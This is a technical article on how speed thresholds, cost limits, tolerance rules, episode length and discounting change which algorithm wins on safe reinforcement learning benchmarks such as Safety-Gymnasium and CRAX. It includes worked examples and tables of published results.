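The release notes don't explain the change. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* shows only one line for release 0.2.0, which mentions updating the speed tasks to v1 and gives the number of the code change. A better-trained PPO agent could account for the five increases, but it wouldn't obviously account for Humanoid's decrease. Hopper's new threshold is also suspiciously close to 0.7463 m/s, the full PPO maximum that the old threshold implies. One version may use half the maximum speed and the other the full maximum, or the match may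 be a coincidence. Different PPO implementations could produce changes as large as those for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but that doesn't prove that they did.

The v0 thresholds were probably in use only briefly, since the change came well before release 1.0.0. OmniSafe supports only the v1 speed tasks for these six robots, so its users can't run v0 by accident. In the project's README, Ji and colleagues list v1 for the ordinary speed tasks but v0 for the multi-agent ones, in which several agents each control part of one robot, so "v0" doesn't always mean a task is outdated.

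### A HalfCheetah at 3.0 m/s

Suppose a HalfCheetah runs at a constant 3.0 m/s for a full episode of 1,000 steps. Under v0, every step is above the threshold of 2.8795 m/s, so the total cost is 1,000, or 40 times the usual limit of 25. Under v1, the threshold is 3.2096 m/s, so the same run has a cost of 0. The robot's movements and reward are identical, but raising the threshold by 11% changes every step from unsafe to safe.

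More generally, the two costs of a run differ by the number of steps that fall between the thresholds:

$$C_{\text{v0}} - C_{\text{v1}} = \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\left[\,2.8795 < v_t \le 3.2096\,\right]$$

Here $v_t$ is the speed at step $t$, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Changing the threshold therefore has little effect on an agent that runs far above or far below both values. In OmniSafe's results, unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 919 on HalfCheetah v1, and the old threshold could add at most 81 to that.

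Constrained agents are affected much more. Reward increases with speed, so good constrained agents tend to run just below the threshold. On HalfCheetah v1, OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS agents must have averaged at least 2.88, 2.95 and 2.97 m/s, respectively, all above the old threshold.

Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium paper reports a reward of 3,025 and a cost of zero for PPO-Lagrangian on a task labeled "HalfCheetahVel", without a version number. The task can't have been v0, because an agent with zero cost would never have exceeded 2.8795 m/s and could have earned at most about 2,880. If it was v1, the agent never exceeded 3.2096 m/s, and it must have spent at least 442 steps between the two thresholds to earn that reward. The same agent would therefore have a cost of at least 442 under v0, almost 18 times the limit.

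Another entry in the same table doesn't fit either version. CPPO-PID, a form of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts its cost weight with a feedback controller, has a reward of 3,337 and a cost of 1.09. If about one step per episode is unsafe, the v1 threshold would cap the reward at roughly 3,210 plus whatever that step added. To reach 3,337, the robot would have had to move at about 120 m/s on that step. The table may contain a mistake, or the reward and cost may come from different evaluations.

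An agent trained on v0 would learn to slow down, and might end up just as safe with a somewhat lower reward. Applying the old threshold to a finished agent leaves out this adaptation, so rescoring can't show which algorithm would perform best after retraining. It does show that published costs can't carry over between versions.

The change in cost between versions also depends on how steadily a robot runs. Suppose two agents' speeds are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.1 m/s and 0.5 m/s. Both exceed the v1 threshold on 25 of 1,000 steps if the steadier agent averages 3.01 m/s and the other averages 2.23 m/s. Under v0, the steadier agent's cost rises to about 910 and the other's to about 97, a ninefold difference between two agents that were equally safe under v1.

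A hinge cost would reduce the jump because it counts only the speed above the threshold. At a constant 3.0 m/s, the total would be about 120 under v0 and 0 under v1. CRAX (Tomilin et al.) offers a hinge cost as an option, but its speed tasks use the binary cost by default.

### Forward speed or speed in the plane

For most robots, Safety-Gymnasium measures speed as Zhang and colleagues did. Running backward counts toward speed, as does moving sideways for robots that can move across a plane.

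Suppose an Ant moves forward at 2.5 m/s and drifts sideways at 1.0 m/s. Its forward speed is below the v1 threshold of 2.6222 m/s, but its combined speed is about 2.69 m/s, so the step incurs a cost. A group that counted only forward speed would score the same step as safe. Since the Ant earns its speed reward only for moving forward, the choice of speed measure affects how much an agent loses by drifting slightly sideways.

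Swimmer is an exception because the library limits only its speed along the x-axis. It moves forward by swinging its body from side to side, which creates sideways speed even when it travels straight ahead. A Swimmer with a forward speed of 0.20 m/s and a sideways speed of 0.15 m/s stays below its threshold of 0.2282, although its speed in the plane is 0.25 m/s. The exception is reasonable, but it appears only in a note in the documentation. Ji and colleagues use the speed in the plane for any agent that moves in two dimensions, so someone who rebuilt Swimmer from their paper would probably do the same.

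### The same numbers in CRAX

The thresholds are now also used outside the library. CRAX has speed tasks at three difficulty levels, and Tomilin and colleagues label their limits as 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times a baseline. They describe the limits as relative to the speed that an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches. A reader would conclude that Level 1 allows full unconstrained speed and Level 3 allows half of it.

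But the Level 1 limits match Safety-Gymnasium's v1 thresholds to two decimal places for all five robots in CRAX's table, and those thresholds are already half of PPO's maximum speed. The three levels therefore allow 50%, 37.5% and 25% of that maximum. For HalfCheetah, the limits are 3.21, 2.41 and 1.60 m/s, and the implied PPO maximum is 6.42 m/s. The Ant's Level 1 limit of 2.62 m/s is about half the speed that the v1 threshold implies an unconstrained Ant could reach, which is about 5.24 m/s.

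The label would mislead someone who added a robot by following the description, because they would train an unconstrained agent and use its full speed as the Level 1 limit. That limit would be about twice as lenient as the existing robots' Level 1 limits, and the new robot's Level 3 would correspond to their Level 1. The label doesn't affect anyone who runs the released code.

### Whether the threshold changes the ranking

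No published experiment appears to have trained the same algorithms on both v0 and v1 and compared the rankings. The closest substitute is in CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues trained the same algorithms on a Humanoid speed task at all three levels, which differ only in their speed limit. The reported results use ten seeds. The table shows the average reward for unconstrained PPO and three methods that met the cost limit of 25 at every level. PPOPID is CRAX's name for the feedback-controller method.

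| Algorithm | Level 1 (1.41 m/s) | Level 2 (1.06 m/s) | Level 3 (0.71 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,376 | 5,966 | 2,583 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | **2,443** | 1,594 | 844 |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 1,259 | **903** |
| P3O | 1,626 | **1,786** | 856 |

The numbers in bold are the highest rewards among the safe methods, and they belong to a different algorithm at each level. P3O earned a third less than PPO-Lagrangian at Level 1 but 12% more at Level 2. The speed threshold alone appears to have reversed their ranking.

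The PPO results are a reason for doubt. PPO ignores cost, so the speed limit shouldn't affect its training. Its rewards at the three levels should be about the same, but the highest is 2.3 times the lowest. Unless something else changed between the levels, that gap comes from chance differences between training runs, and it is much larger than the gaps between the leading safe methods.

P3O's improvement from Level 1 to Level 2 is also hard to attribute to the task. Any policy that meets the limit at 1.06 m/s also meets it at 1.41 m/s and earns the same reward, so a stricter threshold can't raise the best achievable score. P3O must have missed a better policy at Level 1, either through bad luck or because the looser limit somehow made training harder. Repeating both levels with more seeds could help separate these explanations.

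## How the cost limit and the rule for "safe" decide the winner

Two groups can use the same cost function and speed threshold and still name different winners, because each also chooses the cost limit $d$ and how strictly a result must respect it. Many papers treat both choices as minor settings, but a difference of a fraction of a percent in measured cost can decide which algorithm ranks first.

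### Where the limit of 25 comes from

The common limit of 25 goes back to the Safety Gym report. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ in all their constrained experiments and give no reason for the number. They describe the limit as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the release, promised "a standardized method of comparing algorithms", but users of the software had to choose the limit themselves.

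Even among the original tasks, a cost limit of 25 is a moderate restriction in PointGoal1 and a severe one in CarButton2. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among a few hazards, and the cost axis of the published learning curves runs to about 80 per episode. In CarButton2, a wheeled robot has to press the right buttons among many more hazards, and the axis runs to about 300.

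Safety Gym's benchmark had no speed-limit tasks, so the limit of 25 was not chosen for them. OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO agent has an average cost of 919 on the current HalfCheetah speed task. To meet the limit of 25, an agent has to cut that cost by about 97%, whereas Zhang and colleagues required a 50% cut in their version of the task.

A cost limit of 25 has nevertheless become a convention. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for SafePO, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has it in its example code, and Tomilin and colleagues use it for every task in CRAX. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses it for a simulated racing car that incurs a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a barrier.

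Other cost limits are still in use. Researchers who train self-driving agents often aim for zero, because a single collision is a failure. Some experiments on the Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks use a cost limit of 400, which lets a robot break the speed limit on 40% of its steps.

### What counts as meeting the limit

Ray and colleagues proposed ranking any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet the limit, they count one as better only if it has a higher reward without a higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate without a lower reward. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so it includes the harm an agent does while learning.

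When they compared algorithms across many tasks, they relaxed the first part and accepted an average violation "within noise of zero". They had to because, for each training run, they counted only the excess over the limit and treated any cost below the limit as a violation of zero. Suppose an algorithm's runs end with costs normally distributed around exactly 25, with a standard deviation of 10. Half of the runs are over the limit, the runs under it can't offset them, and the average violation is about 4. Only an algorithm that stayed within the limit in every run would score zero.

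This affects the results on their 18 constrained tasks, which are given as fractions of unconstrained PPO's score, averaged over three seeds per task.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

If the violation has to be exactly zero, all three algorithms fail. If up to 3% counts as noise, the two Lagrangian methods pass and CPO still fails. Of those two, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher reward but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate, so neither beats the other under Ray and colleagues' rule. Ranking the safe methods by final reward alone would make TRPO-Lagrangian the winner.

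Later benchmarks often use a cost limit to decide which algorithm wins. In CRAX, an algorithm wins a task if it has the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. Tomilin and colleagues then combine the wins with the percentage of tasks on which the algorithm was safe. The cut-off therefore affects the overall score twice. An algorithm with a cost of 25.1 on a task can neither win it nor count as safe on it.

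#### One row of results, three winners

The FOCOPS paper gives an example of how much the rule for "safe" matters. For HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues limited the discounted total of the robot's speed to 151.99. The table shows their results over ten seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Mean cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1,470.8 ± 40.0 | 150.05 ± 1.40 | 1.3% below |
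| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,141.3 ± 192.4 | 151.53 ± 1.88 | 0.3% below |
| FOCOPS | 1,612.2 ± 25.9 | 152.36 ± 1.55 | 0.2% above |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1,621.6 ± 39.4 | 164.93 ± 2.43 | 8.5% above |

The winner changes with the rule for "safe", even though the agents and their measured scores stay the same. If the mean cost must be at or below the limit, only CPO and PPO-Lagrangian qualify, and CPO wins. With a 1% tolerance, FOCOPS also qualifies and wins. With a 10% tolerance, TRPO-Lagrangian wins.

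FOCOPS's reward lead over CPO is about 141, with a margin of error of roughly ±48 if the two sets of runs are independent, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the confidence interval for FOCOPS's cost, 150.81 to 153.91, includes the limit, so the data can't show whether it breaks the constraint. The strict rule disqualifies the algorithm with the clearly higher reward for exceeding the limit by 0.37, which is well within the margin of error.

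TRPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, almost certainly breaks the constraint, because its entire cost interval (162.50 to 167.36) lies above the limit. Under the 10% tolerance, it effectively ties with FOCOPS, because its reward lead is only 9, with a margin of about ±47. The tolerance barely covers TRPO-Lagrangian, since the top of its cost interval is just above the relaxed limit of 167.19.

Using the intervals still requires a rule for where the burden of proof lies. If an algorithm counts as safe only when its whole interval is below the limit, CPO is the only one that passes. If an algorithm counts as safe unless its whole interval is above the limit, FOCOPS also passes and wins. The first rule makes sense for a real robot that could hurt someone. The second is closer to how Zhang and colleagues discuss their results. They describe FOCOPS as approximately satisfying the constraint but point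 out that TRPO-Lagrangian violates it by nearly 9%.

The winner on Swimmer also changes with the tolerance. The limit is 24.52, and CPO wins under the strict rule with a reward of 20.3. PPO-Lagrangian wins at 1% tolerance with 29.7, and FOCOPS wins at 5% with 31.9. On the other four speed-limit robots and both Circle tasks, FOCOPS has the highest reward and a mean cost below the limit, so it wins at any tolerance. The rule changes the winner on two of the paper's eight tasks, but the general conclusion in favour of FOCOPS still holds.

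#### When and how to measure the cost

An agent can also meet the cost limit at the end of training and exceed it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues took the agent from each algorithm's best seed that met the limit at the end of training and tested it on ten new seeds, for ten episodes either per seed or in total (the description is ambiguous). FOCOPS's HalfCheetah agent then had a mean cost of 158.39, about 4% over the limit, and its Humanoid agent had 21.58 against a limit of 20.14. This is to be expected when agents are chosen partly because their measured cost was low enough, since some of them were probably just lucky in that measurement.

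Another choice is whether to judge safety by the mean cost across seeds or by how many seeds stay below the limit. Tetteh and Fleming added warnings from a pretrained image-and-text model to PPO-Lagrangian, so that the racing car would learn to avoid barriers before it touched them. On the hardest track, their main method had a mean cost of 22.5 over five seeds, with four of the five below the limit of 25. In a separate comparison with three seeds, its mean cost was 30.5, although two of the three were below 25. In the smaller experiment, the method is therefore unsafe if the rule uses the mean but safe if it requires only a majority of seeds to be below the limit.

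The cost limit strongly affects which method wins in this study. A variant that combined the image-and-text model with CPO earned twice the reward of the main method, 63.9 against 31.8, but failed because its cost of 30.9 exceeded the limit of 25. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 11.0, that cost isn't clearly above the limit. A limit of 31 would have made this variant the winner on the published scores, though its cost might have been different if it had been retrained with that limit.

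All of these rules use the total cost, which Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticize in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* for treating rare severe failures like frequent mild ones. In HalfCheetah, for example, 25 separate unsafe steps and one continuous failure of 25 steps (1.25 seconds) both have a total cost of 25. They propose also measuring the expected length of an agent's longest run of unsafe steps.

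### How the limit changes training

Because most constrained algorithms take the limit as an input, it also affects what the agent learns. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the usual rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight that a method such as PPO-Lagrangian puts on cost:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(\lambda_k + \eta\left(J_C - d\right),\, 0\right)$$

Here $k$ counts the updates, $J_C$ is the current average cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight can never fall below zero.

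The example in SafePO's documentation starts with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and an episode cost of 50. With a limit of 25, the formula raises $\lambda$ to 0.876. With a limit of 5, it would rise to 1.576, and with a limit of 400 it would drop to zero. The code then weights reward and cost in the ratio of 1 to $\lambda$. After one update, three agents with identical experience would therefore be trained on different objectives, with cost making up 47% of the total weight at a limit of 25, 61% at a limit of 5 and none at a limit of 400.

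#### Limits near zero

When the limit is small, the weight can rise much faster than it can fall. An agent's cost can be far above the limit but can't be below zero, so each update can raise the weight a lot but lower it by at most $\eta d$. With a step size of 0.035, a weight that has risen to 5 needs at least 6 updates to return to zero at a limit of 25, and at least 29 at a limit of 5. If the limit is zero, the weight can never fall, so any unsafe step during early exploration raises it permanently, even if the agent later learns to behave safely.

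This can make an agent so cautious that it stops doing the task. In the racing study, a PPO-Lagrangian variant with a feedback controller kept its cost to 22.8 but earned a reward of only 0.2. Ray and colleagues found something similar with Doggo, their four-legged robot. Unconstrained algorithms learned to walk, but PPO-Lagrangian ended with a normalised reward of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian with 0.054. These two methods can be ranked, but the ranking is little help in judging which is better at walking safely.

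#### Limits that are too loose or too tight

A limit has no lasting effect if the unconstrained agent would meet it anyway. The weight falls to zero, and PPO-Lagrangian becomes ordinary PPO. Comparing PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian would then amount to comparing PPO with TRPO.

If no policy can meet the limit, the weight keeps rising until it reaches the cap the programmer set. The agent then does little except reduce cost, and every algorithm fails. A cap chosen for one limit may also be too low for a tighter one. Zhang and colleagues capped the weight at 1 for PPO-Lagrangian and at 2 for TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, after testing several values for each. They found the algorithms fairly insensitive to the cap, but a much stricter limit could require a higher one.

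#### Overshooting

The weight also responds late. Because it accumulates past violations, it is often still too high when cost has come down to the limit. Cost then drops further than necessary, the weight falls, and the agent becomes unsafe again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also reacts to the present error and to how fast it is changing. CPPO-PID uses this controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises both the original update rule and the PID version, and adds an estimate of outside disturbances to reduce the swings further.

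How well an update rule works can depend on the limit, because the right weight does. Let $R^*(d)$ be the highest reward possible under limit $d$. Where this curve is smooth, the ideal weight is its slope:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{dR^*}{dd}$$

The weight on cost should equal the extra reward the agent could get if the cost limit rose by one unit. If the curve of reward against cost is close to a straight line, policies with very different costs have nearly the same ideal weight. A small error in the weight can then turn a very cautious agent into a very unsafe one. An update rule for the weight that works well on one part of the curve may work poorly on another.

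### The same methods at two limits

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in which a simple robot navigates around hazards and four with speed limits. Within each task, they varied only the cost limit, so their results are experimental evidence of its effect.

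They first mapped the trade-off between reward and cost by training PPO on each task with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per weight and 35 million steps per run. They then plotted average reward against average cost to estimate the Pareto frontier, the line along which an agent can't gain reward without incurring more cost.

The frontiers have quite different shapes. In the Circle task, reward climbs steeply until cost reaches about 20 and then levels off, so raising the limit from 10 to 15 matters a lot, but raising it from 50 to 100 matters little. In the Button task, the slope is roughly constant. Hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again. A limit of 25 therefore has no consistent meaning across tasks, since it falls near a bend in Hopper's frontier but at no distinctive point in Button's.

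Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the weight: a fixed value taken from the earlier results for each limit, PPO-Lagrangian, and CPPO-PID. They trained each at cost limits of 10 and 25 on the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 on the speed tasks. The middle columns of the table show the method with the highest reward among those whose mean cost met the limit. The last two columns apply a 10% tolerance to the same published averages.

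| Task | Lower limit, strict | Higher limit, strict | Lower limit, 10% tolerance | Higher limit, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Fixed | CPPO-PID | Fixed | CPPO-PID |
| Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | None | PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed |
| Button | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Push | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | CPPO-PID | CPPO-PID |
| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed |
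| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed |
| HalfCheetah | CPPO-PID | Fixed | CPPO-PID | Fixed |
| Ant | CPPO-PID | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | PPO-Lagrangian |

Under the strict rule, the winner changes on six of the eight tasks when the cost limit is raised. Walker2d keeps the same winner, and Goal has none at the higher limit because all three methods exceed it. With a 10% tolerance, the winner also changes on six tasks, this time all but Button and Push. The effect of the limit therefore depends on the rule for "safe", so a paper that reports only one of them hasn't explained how it determined its winner.

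On the Button task with a cost limit of 10, CPPO-PID earned a reward of 3.83 and PPO-Lagrangian only 0.47, but CPPO-PID's cost of 15.56 disqualified it, so PPO-Lagrangian beat it. With a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward, 5.59 against 5.41, but lost to CPPO-PID because its cost of 26.73 was over the limit.

#### How solid the reversals are

Many of the differences are too small to trust. On Hopper at a limit of 400, CPPO-PID beat PPO-Lagrangian by 1,713 to 1,683, but the standard deviations across seeds were 160 and 141. On Ant at the same limit, PPO-Lagrangian led by 2,727 to 2,204, with standard deviations of 1,055 and 4,392. None of the six strict reversals has a clear winner at both limits by a rough test of two standard errors. The experiment gives good reason to doubt rankings from a single limit, but it doesn't firmly establish that any particular ranking reverses.

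Ant's results also suggest that training problems explain part of the change. Raising the limit, like loosening the speed threshold, can't lower the best possible reward, yet PPO-Lagrangian's average reward fell from 3,387 to 2,727, and CPPO-PID's from 3,332 to 2,204. Both methods failed to find policies that they had more or less found under the tighter limit. The ranking at a limit of 400 may mainly reflect which method had fewer failed runs.

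The fixed weight is also an imperfect reference point. On Ant at a limit of 25, it produced an average reward of −2,602, while both automatic methods earned more than 3,300. On Circle at the same limit, its cost was only 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing in the curves from which they chose the weights. They also tested CPPO-PID with only one group of settings, which switched off the part that reacts to the rate of change. Better tuning could change which method wins, even on the same task.

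#### The recommended limits

Based on the frontiers, Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two cost limits for each task, one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter.

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

The usual limit of 25 isn't among the recommended values for any task. But Spoor and colleagues compared update methods on only five of the 17 recommended combinations of task and limit, namely Push at 10 and the four speed tasks at 400. The recommended limits cover different parts of each frontier well, but they shouldn't be taken as the limits at which rankings are known to change.

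### Sweeps with a single algorithm

Zhang and colleagues varied the limit to test whether FOCOPS could meet different ones. They trained it on their six speed-limit robots with limits of 25%, 50% and 75% of unconstrained PPO's cost, or about 76, 152 and 228 for HalfCheetah. They found that FOCOPS learned to meet these limits, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on one convenient setting. But they didn't run CPO or the Lagrangian methods at 25% and 75%, so the experiment can't show whether FOCOPS would still have won at those limits.

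Tetteh and Fleming likewise ran one of their PPO-Lagrangian variants at limits of 15 and 35 in addition to the usual 25. A sweep like this can show how one method trades reward for safety. Even if that method's results hardly changed, a competitor's might have changed enough to alter the ranking. Detecting a ranking reversal requires running at least two algorithms at the same two limits, as Spoor and colleagues did.

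### One limit or a curve

A single fixed limit gives every paper the same target and prevents authors from trying several limits and reporting the one at which their method looks best. It also matches how people usually state safety requirements. Ray and colleagues argue that there is generally a point beyond which reducing cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. An engineer with such a requirement mainly needs to know which method works best at that point.

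But a simulated cheetah has no such requirement. Nobody has shown that 25 unsafe steps are acceptable and 26 are not, so an algorithm's success at a limit of 25 is interesting mainly if it also succeeds at nearby limits. Spoor and colleagues conclude that a single point on the frontier isn't enough to judge an algorithm and recommend testing at several limits.

A curve also makes the choice of tolerance less important, because readers can compare rewards at the same cost. The FOCOPS results for HalfCheetah allow a rough version of this comparison. Running 0.01 m/s faster adds about 1 to the discounted cost and 10 to the reward over 1,000 steps, ignoring any change in the penalty for large actions. If each algorithm changed its speed just enough to meet the limit exactly, FOCOPS would lose about 4 points of reward and end at roughly 1,608, TRPO-Lagrangian would lose about 129 and end at roughly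 1,492, and CPO would gain about 19 and end at roughly 1,490. FOCOPS would clearly win, and the other two would be tied. This estimate assumes steady running and skips retraining, but it is more informative than checking whether each average cost was above or below 151.99.

Curves have drawbacks too. Two algorithms' curves can cross, leaving no overall winner, so the reader still has to decide which costs matter. The frontier also depends on the algorithm that produced it, so it isn't a fixed property of the task. In preliminary tests, Spoor and colleagues found that SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, gave differently shaped curves from PPO. A curve of final results also leaves out the harm done during training, which Ray and colleagues wanted to measure with the cost rate.

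The most practical objection is the computing time required. The eight frontiers took 2,000 training runs at about 23 processor core-hours each, or about 46,000 core-hours in total. Comparing three methods at one limit on the same tasks took 240 runs, so adding a second limit requires far less computing time than mapping the frontiers. Researchers could keep the limit of 25 for comparison with earlier work, add one or two limits fixed in advance, and publish the mean cost and its spread so that readers can apply their own tolerance. Faster simulators also weaken the objection. Tomilin and colleagues report that training on CRAX is up to 200 times faster than on comparable CPU-based benchmarks.

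## Episode length, early termination and discounting

A cost limit applies to the total cost of an episode, so it means little without the episode's length. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe in an episode of 1,000 steps, 5% in an episode of 500 and 12.5% in an episode of 200.

### One limit, four episode lengths

Tomilin and colleagues use a limit of 25 for every task in CRAX, but their episodes have four different lengths.

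| Episode length | CRAX tasks | Share of steps that may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Reach | 12.5% |
| 500 | Lift | 5% |
| 1,000 | Goal, Circle, Height | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | Push, Pathway, Velocity | 1.25% |

The percentages are based on a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, which isn't true of every task. In Height, for example, the cost grows as the robot rises further above an imaginary ceiling.

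Episode length affects comparisons between the speed tasks in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. At the easiest level, both libraries use the same speed thresholds and the usual cost limit. But CRAX's default episodes are twice as long, so a robot may break the speed limit on only half as large a share of its steps. Tomilin and colleagues avoided this mismatch when they compared the two Ant tasks, but their main results use the default length. Unconstrained PPO averages a cost of 1,153 on the Humanoid speed task, which would be impossible in 1,000 steps at a cost of 1 per step. Anyone who copied the speed threshold and cost limit but used the more common 1,000-step episodes would get an easier task.

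The duration of a step also varies by robot. The limit of 25 unsafe steps allows 1.25 seconds of speeding for HalfCheetah but only 0.2 seconds for Hopper, which acts every 0.008 seconds.

Dividing the total cost by the number of steps gives the cost per step, which makes episodes of different lengths easier to compare but not equivalent. A robot that starts from rest needs time to exceed the speed limit, and this safe start takes up a larger share of a short episode.

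### Episodes that end early

For many robots, an episode can also end early if the robot falls. In CRAX, which follows the usual MuJoCo convention, an episode ends when the robot's torso leaves a permitted range of heights or angles. This rule applies to Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, but not to HalfCheetah. Hopper has one of the tightest ranges, and its episode ends if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

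Suppose a Hopper breaks the speed limit on 5% of its steps and falls at step 400. Its total cost is 20, which is within a limit of 25. If it learns to stay upright for all 1,000 steps and still speeds 5% of the time, its cost rises to 50, which exceeds the limit. The robot hops better and speeds no more often, but the benchmark now classifies it as unsafe. Over a million steps, both versions would have 50,000 violations.

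Constrained training can encourage falling. If the weighted cost of the remaining steps exceeds their reward on average, a PPO-Lagrangian agent does better by falling, which ends the episode. Falling also forfeits future reward, so this happens only when the weight on cost is high or the agent has few safe ways to earn reward. A designer can discourage it by penalizing the fall itself. Tomilin and colleagues do this in Pathway, where a robot has to avoid stepping on hazards, but not in their speed tasks.

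Readers can spot the problem if a paper reports episode length next to cost. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Hopper-Velocity* lists both for seven methods. Its figures appear to come from *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, which compares its own rule for updating the cost weight with four other constrained algorithms (RCPO, PDO, CUP and IPO). Methods with "ADRC" in their names use the new rule, and CPPO-ADRC is its PPO version. The last column of the table is the cost divided by the average episode length, times 1,000.

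| Method | Reward | Cost per episode | Episode length | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO-ADRC | 1,249 | 9.3 | 818 | 11.3 |
| CPPO-ADRC | 1,323 | 10.4 | 910 | 11.5 |
| TRPO-ADRC | 1,471 | 10.7 | 1,000 | 10.7 |
| PDO | 1,177 | 18.0 | 798 | 22.6 |
| CUP | 1,327 | 26.9 | 854 | 31.5 |
| IPO | 1,216 | 27.6 | 797 | 34.6 |
| RCPO | 1,555 | 37.5 | 979 | 38.3 |

TRPO-ADRC has the third-lowest cost per episode but the lowest cost per step, because it is the only method whose robot always stayed up for the full 1,000 steps. The three leading methods are very close, and the leaderboard reports no spread across seeds, so this reversal may be noise. Correcting for episode length moves no method across the usual limit of 25, although it brings PDO much closer. The correction also slightly reduces the benefit of the new rule for RCPO. The rule cut cost per episode by 75%, but episodes also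 became 16% shorter, so cost per step fell by 70%.

### Runs of unsafe steps

Cost per step still hides how long each violation lasts. The measure that Eckel and colleagues proposed for this is called the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For a batch $D$ of training episodes, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divide it by the episode's length, and keep the largest result:

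$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

Here $m_\tau$ is the longest run in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the number of steps in the episode. EMCC is the average of these values over many batches. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches, to focus on the most dangerous exploration.

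Which algorithm looks safer can depend on the measure. On Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task with a point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost per step of 0.17 over all of training. SAC-Lagrangian, which applies the same kind of cost weight to SAC, had a cost per step of 0.33. But in the last third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.58 and SAC-Lagrangian's was 0.21. TRPO-Lagrangian broke the constraint less often, but its worst violations lasted much longer.

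Eckel and colleagues also argue that EMCC corrects for early termination, and they test this on the Hopper speed task. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a version of SAC that replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a smoothed barrier function. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB, so they conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely.

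That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Dividing by episode length removes the advantage of falling early but can make falling early a disadvantage. A robot that speeds for 34 steps in a row and falls at step 40 scores 0.85, while one that speeds for 760 steps out of 1,000 scores 0.76. TRPO-Lagrangian also collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB only one, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. The results are averages over just three seeds, and TRPO-Lagrangian had a much lower EMCC than SAC-LB in the last two thirds of training.

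An unsafe agent can also have a low EMCC. In Circle2D, a small test environment that Eckel and colleagues built, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest path through the forbidden area. On three of the four levels, its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5, but its EMCC was low late in training because the crossing was quick. They recommend reading EMCC alongside total cost.

### What discounting hides

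Discounting gives the early steps of an episode more weight than later ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, the first 300 carry 95% and the first 500 carry more than 99%.

Take the speed task that Zhang and colleagues used for FOCOPS, where the cost is the robot's speed and the discounted limit for HalfCheetah is 151.99. Suppose the robot runs at 1 m/s for 500 steps and then at 6 m/s for the next 500. Its discounted cost is

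$$\sum_{t=0}^{499} 0.99^t \cdot 1 \;+\; \sum_{t=500}^{999} 0.99^t \cdot 6 \;\approx\; 99.3 + 3.9 \;\approx\; 103$$

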